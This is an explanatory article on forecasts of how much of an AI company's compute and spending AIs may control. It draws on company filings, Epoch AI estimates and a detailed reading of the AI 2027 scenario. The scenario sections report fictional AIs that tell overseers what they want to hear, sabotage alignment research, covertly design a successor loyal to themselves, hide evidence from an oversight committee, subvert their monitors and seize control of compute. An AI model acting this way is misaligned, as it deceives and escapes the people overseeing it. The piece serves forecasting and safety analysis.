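# Scenario forecasts of how much of an AI company's compute and spending AIs will control

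## How an AI company's compute is divided, and what it means for AIs to control it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use very large numbers of specialised chips to develop AI models and run them for customers. Compute is the processing capacity of these chips. It is these companies' largest cost and one of the main limits on the speed of their research, so whoever divides it up decides much of what a company does next.

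Since 2025, several groups of forecasters have described how AI systems might take over the job of dividing an AI company's compute. In their scenarios, AIs first do most of a leading company's research, and in some they go on to make the decisions about chips and money. The forecast dates differ by years, partly because the forecasters disagree about what has to have happened by then. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projects that the share of the leading company's compute available for research (everything except serving customers and monitoring) will rise only from about 65% in 2024 to 83% at the end of 2027. Most of the growth in AI control in that scenario therefore comes from AIs taking over decisions that people used to make.

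### What the chips do

Dean sorts a company's compute into six uses. Training runs produce the models. In the pre-training stage, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training is meant to improve how it reasons and acts, largely by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Synthetic data generation uses existing models to write training material for later ones. Companies plan to discard much of the output. Dean guesses that OpenAI generated about sixteen tokens (word fragments) with GPT-4o for each one good enough to keep.

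Research experiments test ideas, such as a new model architecture, usually at a smaller scale than the runs that lead to a product. Research automation means running AI agents that do research themselves. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools, a definition that is workable here too. External deployment means running models for paying customers and the public. Monitoring means using models to check the inputs and outputs of other models. Dean supposes that a monitor reads half of the traffic of the models it checks and uses a tenth as much compute as they do for the same traffic, so monitoring takes about a twentieth as much compute as those models.

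A company can move much of its compute from one of these uses to another. Anthropic runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), and does not disclose how it decides the split. Large training runs are harder to move because they need well-connected chips. Dean thinks OpenAI had one well-connected cluster of about 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in 2024, and that its other sites had links too poor to support a larger single training run. Experiments, data generation and agents break up into smaller jobs more easily, so reallocating compute for them mostly just requires someone to decide to do it.

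### Three measures of AI control

The simplest measure is compute *used by* AI workers, the share that runs the agents doing the company's research. Compute *directed by* AI workers also includes compute for the experiments, data generation and training that the agents design and launch. Compute *at the discretion of* AI workers is the share that agents can reassign without a person approving the particular use.

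A hypothetical company has a million H100-equivalents of compute (one H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the processing performance of one H100). Its AI agents design and launch nearly all of its experiments, most of its synthetic data jobs and a few of its training runs. Every job waits in a queue until a staff member approves it, and staff also set the number of agents.

| Use | Share of all compute | Directed by agents | At agents' discretion |
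|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Synthetic data | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| Experiments | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Running research agents | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| External deployment | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 40% | 0% |

AI workers at this company can use 5% of its compute, direct 40% of it and have discretion over none of it at the same time. If the company stops requiring approval for the jobs that agents launch, the share of compute at AI discretion can rise from 0% to 40% overnight, even if every chip keeps doing the same task.

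The measures also require different evidence. A company can meter the compute its agents use, and it can determine how much discretion they have by examining its access rules closely. For example, agents that are allowed to start other agents without asking already have a little discretion. Direction is harder to determine. If a researcher poses a question, an agent writes the code and picks the settings, and the researcher glances at the plan before the run starts, two honest auditors could disagree about who designed the experiment.

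### Degrees of delegation

When a company delegates the least authority, an agent proposes a run and a person approves it before it starts. Compute at AI discretion is then zero by definition, however closely the person checks the proposal. A reviewer can study each proposal when there are five a day, but mostly can't when there are five hundred. How often reviewers reject or change proposals would be useful evidence of how closely they check them.

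The company delegates more when people pick a project, give an agent a fixed budget for it, such as 2,000 chips for a month, and let the agent choose the runs. Those chips are at AI discretion, and if the agent chooses badly, the company loses a month's use of them.

An AI has even more control when it divides the research budget between projects. It can then shut down one line of work and give its chips to another, so it decides which questions the company studies and how much compute goes to AI safety research. It controls how all the research compute is used, though people still decide how much there is.

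Delegation is greatest when an AI sets both the size of the budget and the priorities. It decides how to divide compute between research and paying customers, whether to rent more capacity, and whether to keep a model for internal use. The AI then has discretion over all of the company's compute, including external deployment.

People might keep the power to take back any control they give AIs. This power is weaker than approval in advance, because if a board can cancel an AI's budget next week, the AI still decides how to use the chips this week. "AIs run the research" could describe any arrangement from an AI with a fixed monthly budget to one that sets the company's priorities, and years might pass between those two.

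### Money spent on agents and money that agents spend

Money spent on agents is also easily confused with money that agents control. *Data Insights*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This measures spending on agents. A researcher can spend $10,000 on an agent that tidies old code and controls no budget. Conversely, an agent that costs a few hundred dollars to run may design an experiment that uses 1,000 H100s for a week. That experiment would cost $336,000 at $2 an hour per H100, which Epoch AI treats as the general industry rate in its estimates for 2024.

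Compute is also only part of what an AI company pays for. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses. The rest includes pay for about 5,300 staff (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*), marketing, and fees to the partners that resell its models. An AI that decided how to use every chip would have had a say in how the company used what a little over half of this money bought, but might have had no say in how much the company spent.

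Contracts narrow the choice further. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile adds that about half of the total falls due before the end of 2030. Under the Google and Amazon deals, Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. An AI that took over Anthropic's budget in 2028 would still be bound by these commitments.

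An AI in the managers' place would still have real choices. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027. Anthropic also rents capacity at short notice for a higher price. Rijo puts spending on compute under short-term commitments at $5.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion. So about half of that spending was under commitments that managers, or an AI in their place, could revisit fairly soon.

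### How leading companies divide their compute now

No leading company publishes a breakdown of its compute into the six uses. Outsiders can estimate a coarser split between research and development (R&D) and inference (running models) for users.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. This gave about $5 billion for R&D and about $2 billion for inference. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. They also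 presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the share that went to serving users of OpenAI's models was higher than these figures suggest.

By 2025, OpenAI's compute had shifted to a roughly even split between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Other figures are consistent with this, though R&D may have been slightly ahead. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and the press put its total cloud bill at $16 billion. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft and that its cost of revenue (the cost of delivering its products) was $7.5 billion, though neither figure is purely compute.

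Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, based on press reports and the company's own late projections. The total of $6.8 billion is a little low compared with the Wall Street Journal's figure of $7.3 billion for the year's computing, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 26 October, provides better evidence. Tom's Hardware calculated from the accounts that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27%, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, accounted for most of the remainder in 2026.

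| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (roughly three quarters) | about $2 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion (66%) | at most $3.02 billion | Tom's Hardware |

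The best estimate for a leading company today is therefore that R&D takes between half and two thirds of compute and users take most of the rest. These are shares of spending, and the shares of chips could be somewhat different because Anthropic pays more per unit for capacity rented at short notice. Anthropic also told investors that customer demand exceeded its available compute throughout, so it was giving most of its compute to R&D while it had customers it could not fully serve. An AI that set the company's priorities would make this kind of decision.

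Much less is known about the division inside R&D. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024, roughly 10% of R&D compute. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D work. Dean guesses that in the same year experiments used only 4% of all compute and training runs used 40%. Both estimates could be right if OpenAI spent heavily on large runs that never led to a release, but it is also quite possible that Dean's figure for experiments is too low.

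There is no public figure for the share of an AI company's compute that AI agents use or direct. Anthropic's filing combines the compute that runs Claude for the company's own researchers with training compute in a single item, so it gives no useful estimate of the share that agents use. It also doesn't report the share they direct.

These are shares of a large but limited part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's later medians are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together these come to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world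 total if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about half if they take two. The Google DeepMind figure is especially uncertain (90% interval: 1.0 to 2.5 million) because Google splits its chips between DeepMind, outside cloud customers and products such as recommender systems. If AI workers directed 40% of OpenAI's compute, as in the invented company, they would direct 4% to 6% of the world's.

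OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of this hardware. Cloud companies also run the two developers' models on capacity that these totals exclude. Epoch AI thinks this capacity might add around 25% to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI earns revenue from it but does not operate it, so neither OpenAI's staff nor its AIs could reassign it.

### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

Estimates of the present rest on accounts and press reports. Published claims about the future are of several kinds, and a date means something different in each. A scenario describes one concrete path in order, and it has to give every quantity a value even where there is no good evidence for one. In the supplement, Dean calls the projection of world chip production an informed forecast, but calls the division of compute inside the leading company "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean also warns that the division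 depends far more heavily than the chip projection does on the rapid progress in AI that *AI 2027* describes, so it is a guess about how a company would use its chips if its AIs improved that fast.

A detailed scenario is also less likely than any one of its steps. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. So an author can think a scenario is worth writing and still expect events to go differently.

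A forecast here means a set of probabilities spread over many dates. Its most likely year can come well before its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance to 2027, more than to any other year, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and 58% to later or never. A scenario set in 2027 would illustrate this forecaster's most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks the event probably won't happen before 2030.

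A recommendation is a claim about what companies or governments should do. A description of a company where people still approve every large use of compute may be a prediction or a recommendation. If companies stop requiring those approvals, the prediction was wrong, but the recommendation could still be right.

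## AI 2027: control passes to AIs within one year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its research during 2027. In January, people at OpenBrain decide what to study and AI agents do much of the work. By September, AIs make most of the research decisions and the staff can barely follow them. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and an AI called Agent-5 has complete control of the company's compute by mid-2028.

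*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. The AI Futures Project team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped it and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, but they still call much of the result guesswork. In a note to the web edition, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Their median dates were somewhat later, and they have since moved them later still.

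AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends to describe 2025 and 2026, so it treats that part of the forecast as more reliable than the part about 2027. It estimates that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster, so the changes it fits into that year could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### Why the authors expect a fast handover

OpenBrain's managers want AIs that speed up AI research, because they are racing against a Chinese company, DeepCent, and against American rivals three to nine months behind. They start with coding, because OpenBrain has a lot of its own code to train on and tests can quickly show whether a program works. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In the METR measurements that AI Futures Project cites,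 this "time horizon" doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend keeps speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person years. In the scenario this is enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. AI Futures Project is very unsure what time horizon such a coder would need.

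OpenBrain then uses its automated coders to build training tasks for the skills that AIs still lack. The most important is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. In one kind of task, a thousand copies of the AI share a few hundred chips, work together on research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. OpenBrain also lets a model use a lot of compute on a problem, keeps the best answers, and trains the next version to reach them directly. This loop already works for maths and coding, where answers are easy to check. AI 2027 expects it to work more widely by 2027 because it assumes that models will by then be good at judging work that has no single right answer. Much of the forecast depends on this assumption, because people would keep choosing the experiments if AIs became superb coders but stayed mediocre judges of research.

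AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI help, even counting the time spent waiting for experiments. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more compute accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

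Sceptics object that a shortage of chips would slow down even brilliant AIs. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replies in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. The scenario does assume that scarce compute limits progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Forecasters disagree about whether scarce compute would slow progress more than the scenario assumes.

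To date each later milestone, the AI Futures Project estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help, then shortens that estimate using a multiplier for how much AIs speed up the research. For example, a step that would take people ten years takes one year at a constant multiplier of 10. The superhuman coder arrives in March (with a multiplier of 4), an AI that outdoes people at every part of AI research in August (25), a vastly better one in November (250), and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at every intellectual task, in December (2,000). Because each step speeds up the next, if the multiplier for the spring is too high, every later milestone would arrive later than forecast.

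In AI 2027, AIs gain control because people hand decisions over to them, which fast research alone wouldn't bring about. People do this because the AIs have a good record, checking their work takes longer than doing it, and a rival is only months behind. No one at OpenBrain ever has to decide to put an AI in charge. This part of the argument could hold even if the dates are wrong by years.

### Who chooses the experiments during 2027

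The scenario's text and Dean's compute supplement sometimes give different numbers for the AI workforce. The supplement's figures are quarterly averages.

| Month in 2027 | Leading AI | Copies, scenario | Copies, supplement | Multiplier, scenario | Multiplier, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | not given | 300,000 | 3 | 4 |
| March | Agent-3 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 300,000 | 4 | 4 |
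| June | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 10 | 10 |
| August | Agent-3 | not given | 500,000 | 25 | 50 |
| September | Agent-4 | 300,000 at about 50 times human speed | 500,000 | 50 | 50 |

In January, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and coding experiments, but its research taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Every researcher now manages a team of agents, choosing the questions and leaving the agents to work out how to answer them. An auditor might already say that AIs direct a good part of the experiments.

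By March, thousands of Agent-2 copies work as automated researchers and help make the discoveries that lead to Agent-3, which takes over the coding. OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the agents and supply research taste, which has been hard to train because there are few examples to learn from and it takes a long time to find out whether an experiment was a good idea. People therefore still make the most important choices.

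In April, people need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in a day, so OpenBrain has copies of Agent-2 do some of the supervision. A company in this position could still require a person to approve every run, but it would lose most of the speed it had just gained. AI 2027 doesn't describe OpenBrain's approval rules, so it is hard to tell exactly when AIs start deciding how compute is used.

AIs are choosing the experiments by about June. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. The agents run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results up the chain. The best human researchers still contribute ideas, but the agents often reply that they tested the same idea in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. People give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the agents produce.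 But research would go only half as fast if the people left.

Agent-3 has some discretion over compute by this point. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that it decides how much effort each task deserves and can create more copies of itself to get through a bottleneck. It probably also decides on many of the small experiments, since no staff could read so many proposals. In January, 200 people at OpenBrain knew Agent-2's full capabilities. If those 200 had to oversee every agent in June, each would be responsible for 1,250 agents.

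People still make the largest allocation decisions in June. Because compute is scarce, OpenBrain decides to keep training its existing model rather than start new giant training runs. Agent-3 suggests how to divide resources, and managers become less sceptical over the next few months as its short-term suggestions turn out well. Its advice is less useful where the effects of a decision are hard to evaluate, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. On the scale of delegation set out earlier, the AI chooses the runs and advises on the budget, which people still set.

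In August, government officials start to take the possibility of a rogue AI seriously. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The system lets people take back control, but it doesn't let them approve uses of compute in advance.

Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. The 300,000 copies think so fast that a week is like about a year for them. AI 2027 compares the AIs' relationship with the staff to OpenBrain's relationship with its board of directors. Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily operations and handles its cybersecurity. Copies of Agent-3 still check every line of Agent-4's code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are.

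The safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. For example, its performance on some alignment tasks (work on making AIs pursue the goals people intend) improves when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been sabotaging them. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. The scenario's two endings depend on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

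Within about nine months, AIs at OpenBrain go from carrying out people's ideas to choosing nearly all the experiments. Full control of compute takes longer and happens in only one ending.

### What the chips do in the meantime

Dean's supplement lists the share of the leading company's compute that goes to each of the six uses in every period. The 2024 figures are estimates for OpenAI, and those for the last quarter of 2027 are for the case where OpenBrain keeps racing.

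| | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Compute spending in the period | $5.4 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
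| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The shares for the second and third quarters of 2027 add up to 99% because of rounding.

Experiments' share of compute grows the most, from 4% to 35%. Dean expects experiments to become a tighter bottleneck once AIs supply most of the research labour. Training takes a smaller share because OpenBrain starts no large pre-training runs in 2027 and mostly keeps improving the large model it trained in 2026. External deployment falls to 13% because OpenBrain delays the release of its best models and uses them on its own research. Serving customers still takes about 2 million H100e at the end of 2027, more than 20 times as much as in 2024.

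In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses only a small share of its compute to run its AI researchers. The share rises from 1% in 2024 to 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027, and it stays at 6% throughout that year even as the agents become far more capable. Dean argues that a larger share would leave OpenBrain with plenty of research labour but too little compute to test its ideas.

In the supplement, Dean puts experiment compute in 2024 at 10,000 H100s and, for a rough check elsewhere, assumes 1,000 employees, which gives 10 H100s each. At the end of 2027, 600,000 agents share 5.25 million H100e for experiments, or just under 9 each. But each agent produces 430 tokens a second, 30 to 40 times the human thinking speed the scenario assumes. So for the same amount of thinking, an agent has roughly a fortieth of the experiment compute that an employee had in 2024. If OpenBrain doubled the agents' share of compute to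 12% and took the extra chips from experiments, it would have 1.2 million agents with fewer than 4 H100e each.

This is a good reason for a low share, but not for 6% in particular rather than 3% or 10%. In the supplement's summary, Dean gives a range of 5% to 10%. The number of agents can grow even if the share stays fixed, because the company has more chips and the models need less compute to run. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of copies rises from 300,000 to 600,000 and their speed almost doubles, while the average model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) to 2 trillion.

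The same chips can run many slow agents or fewer fast ones. Dean calculates that 1,000 specialised chips of a kind OpenBrain might build in 2027 could run about 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. A company would prefer the first arrangement for exploring many ideas at once and the second for finishing a single chain of reasoning quickly. In the scenario, Agent-3 makes such choices by June.

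Dean also divides the compute for synthetic data, experiments and agents between making AIs more capable and making them aligned. Alignment gets 5% of this compute in 2024 and 3% at the end of 2027, or about 1% and 2% of all compute. An AI that set the research budget could change the split between capability and alignment considerably without visibly changing how much compute goes to each of the six uses.

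Dean labels these usage figures a "best guess", and that label should also apply to the number of agents. Dean presents the analysis of copies and speeds as informed, and its hardware calculations are detailed, but it starts from the guess that agents get 6% of compute. At 3%, the same hardware would run half as many copies at the same speed.

### How much compute the AIs could control

The supplement has no row for AI control, but its breakdown of compute use gives a range. At the end of 2027, the agents use 6% of compute. If they also direct every experiment, they control 41%, and if they direct all synthetic data generation and training as well, they control 83%. Spending that quarter is $45 billion, so these shares equal about $2.7 billion, $18 billion and $37 billion.

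| What AIs direct | 2024 | 2026 | Q4 2027 | Spending in Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the compute that runs them | 1% | 4% | 6% | $2.7 billion |
| Experiments as well | 5% | 10% | 41% | $18 billion |
| Data generation and training as well | 65% | 70% | 83% | $37 billion |

These figures are calculated from Dean's table, and neither Dean nor AI 2027 forecasts any of them as a measure of AI control. The two higher figures assume that AIs direct all the work of each kind, including every training run, so they are upper bounds on the research compute that AIs direct. They don't measure how much of that compute AIs could reassign without approval.

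The 2024 column shows how loose an upper bound can be. Research took 65% of compute that year, but people directed nearly all of it. Dean describes research automation in 2024 as little more than employees trying out new models early, with about 16 minutes of AI output per employee per day. AIs therefore directed about 1% of compute at most.

If AIs direct all research compute by the end of 2027, the share of compute they control rises from about 1% to 83%, or 82 percentage points. Most of that increase, 64 points, comes from AIs taking control of compute that already went to research in 2024, when people decided how to use it. The other 18 points come from research growing at the expense of other uses.

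If people instead keep control of training and synthetic data, the share of compute that AIs direct rises from about 1% to 41%, mostly because experiments grow from 4% to 35% of compute. The conclusion that authority shifts more than the allocation of compute does therefore depends on AIs also taking over training and data generation, which together use 42% of compute at the end of 2027.

The narrative supports this better for late 2027 than for the middle of the year. In June, the company still decides whether to start a giant training run, so AIs direct perhaps 31% of compute (6% for the agents and 25% for experiments), plus whatever part of data generation they run. By November, in the racing ending, Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, and probably has some say in how OpenBrain trains it. If OpenBrain races, AIs could therefore plausibly direct close to 83% of compute at the end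 of the year, though AI 2027 never gives a figure.

The outer bound is also more robust than the middle one. If experiments took more than 4% of compute in 2024 and training took that much less, the 5% in the table would rise but the 65% would not change.

The shares alone don't show how much compute the agents use, because the total also grows. Dean forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 60-fold, from 250,000 H100e in 2024 to 15 million at the end of 2027. The 6% that runs agents at that point is 900,000 H100e, more than three times the company's total in 2024.

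### Where the scenario and the supplement disagree

Some of the differences between the two documents are small. The scenario gives experiments 25% of compute in June, the last month of the second quarter, which is roughly consistent with the supplement's 21% for that quarter and 28% for the third. The supplement's multipliers are quarterly averages but seem to follow the milestones. For example, the supplement gives 2,000 for the last quarter of 2027, although the scenario reaches superintelligence only in December.

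The numbers of agents are harder to reconcile. The supplement has 1.5 to 1.7 times as many copies as the scenario in each quarter, even though both devote 6% of compute to them. Different speeds might explain part of the gap. Dean's summary also gives about a million copies at the end of 2027, while the detailed table gives 600,000. The numbers of coders don't match either. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that each superhuman coder uses the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3. At that rate, 200,000 copies would make 25,000 coders, half as many as the scenario has.

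A larger discrepancy concerns total compute. In a note on Agent-4, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the project's compute at 100 million H100e in September 2027. Dean forecasts 12 million for the leading company in that quarter and 100 million for the whole world at the end of the year, so the note probably uses the world total by mistake. Another note allocates 1% of compute to monitoring, whereas the supplement allocates 3% to 4%. AI 2027 calculates that 1% would let Agent-3 check only a tenth of what Agent-4 produces, so it's hard to see how Agent-3 could go over every line of code.

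The supplement also has two sets of spending figures that disagree. Its usage table adds up to $30 billion for 2026 and $120 billion for 2027, while its financial projections give $40 billion and $100 billion. If spending in the last quarter of 2027 were scaled down to match the $100 billion total, the compute directed by AIs would cost at most about $31 billion instead of $37 billion.

None of this changes the shares much, and the 6% for running agents is the same in both documents. But it does mean the numbers of copies and the dollar amounts are illustrations, reliable to within a factor of two at best.

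### What happens to control of compute in the two endings

In AI 2027's racing ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders apply quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 at work in November 2027. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees evidence for trusting it and never sees evidence that would make the committee stop using it. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy, partly so it can improve data centres and power plants and develop profitable products.

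By mid-2028, Agent-5 has "complete control over OpenBrain's compute". It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but this no longer restrains it, because the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations and it has subverted the whole system of older AIs that are supposed to monitor it. In 2030, its successor kills nearly everyone. AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a realistic chance of controlling their own future, about half a year before Agent-5's control of compute is complete.

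In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, humans isolate several older versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions can't coordinate, and their contradictory answers incriminate Agent-4. This persuades OpenBrain to shut it down and go back to older models. The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that people can read its thoughts. In exchange, OpenBrain accepts slower research, since Safer-1 speeds it up 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

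OpenBrain can perhaps do this because its closest rival is two months behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead assumes that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only one month behind. The later scenario also differs from the slowdown ending on the shutdown of Agent-4.

At the same time, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. If AIs directed 83% of OpenBrain's compute, they would direct about 42% of the world's AI compute, compared with 17% before the sale. AIs could therefore direct more compute in the ending where people stay in charge than in the other ending, at least at first.

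The difference is who has authority over the AIs. An expanded Oversight Committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President, must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AIs, so none can secretly use the AIs against the others. AIs still do all the coding and most of the thinking, while human researchers read the reports and argue about whether to trust them.

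Even in this ending, people come to have little control over the research. By April 2028, almost half a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed, and the human researchers can't keep up. Safer-4, the superintelligent AI in this ending, is deployed based on tests and safety arguments that AIs mostly wrote. It turns out to be aligned. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

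Later in 2028, the United States and China agree to replace their AI chips with new ones that run only treaty-compliant AIs. This limits what any future owner can do with the chips, whether that owner is a company, a committee or an AI. The racing ending has a similar agreement in 2029, but its new AI serves the misaligned AIs that designed it.

In both endings, AIs also direct a great deal of spending outside the company. In the racing ending, the United States and China have special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules and AI acts as central planner, deciding what to build. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in these zones. Agent-5 tells human workers exactly how to build the factories, and most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

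The slowdown ending has similar zones. OpenBrain, now valued at $10 trillion, starts buying and converting car factories. AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of American car factories could produce about 100,000 robots a month. By May 2028, AIs talk to every supplier by phone, watch factory workers through cameras, and tell them how to install each piece of equipment. People still set some of the priorities. The President at first chooses to compete with China rather than seek a deal, and the Pentagon gets the first robots.

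Investment in the zones runs to trillions of dollars, much more than the $100 billion to $120 billion OpenBrain spends on compute in 2027. An AI could therefore direct far more spending on factories than on compute, but AI 2027 does not estimate how much of that money AIs could spend without a person's approval.

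## Later forecasts: the same transfer between 2028 and the 2030s

When the team started writing *AI 2027*, the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median, Eli Lifland explains in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. In the same post, Scott Alexander suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

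The team pushed its dates back in December 2025, then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. The order of events hardly changed. The forecasts differ mainly in when AIs take over the coding and how long people keep choosing the experiments afterward.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which simulates software research at a leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, or training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If better algorithms let a company train an equally good model on a tenth of the chips, its effective compute rises tenfold without any new hardware.

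The simulation starts with coding. As effective compute grows, AIs can do a larger share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve. Near the top of the curve is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when AIs would reach this milestone, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed what horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo's guess was three years of skilled human work at 80% success, while Lifland's was more than a century.

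Faster coding speeds up research much less than one might expect. Coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, so under the model's default settings, a hundred times as many coders get as much done as the original team working ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and coding labour can only partly make up for a shortage.

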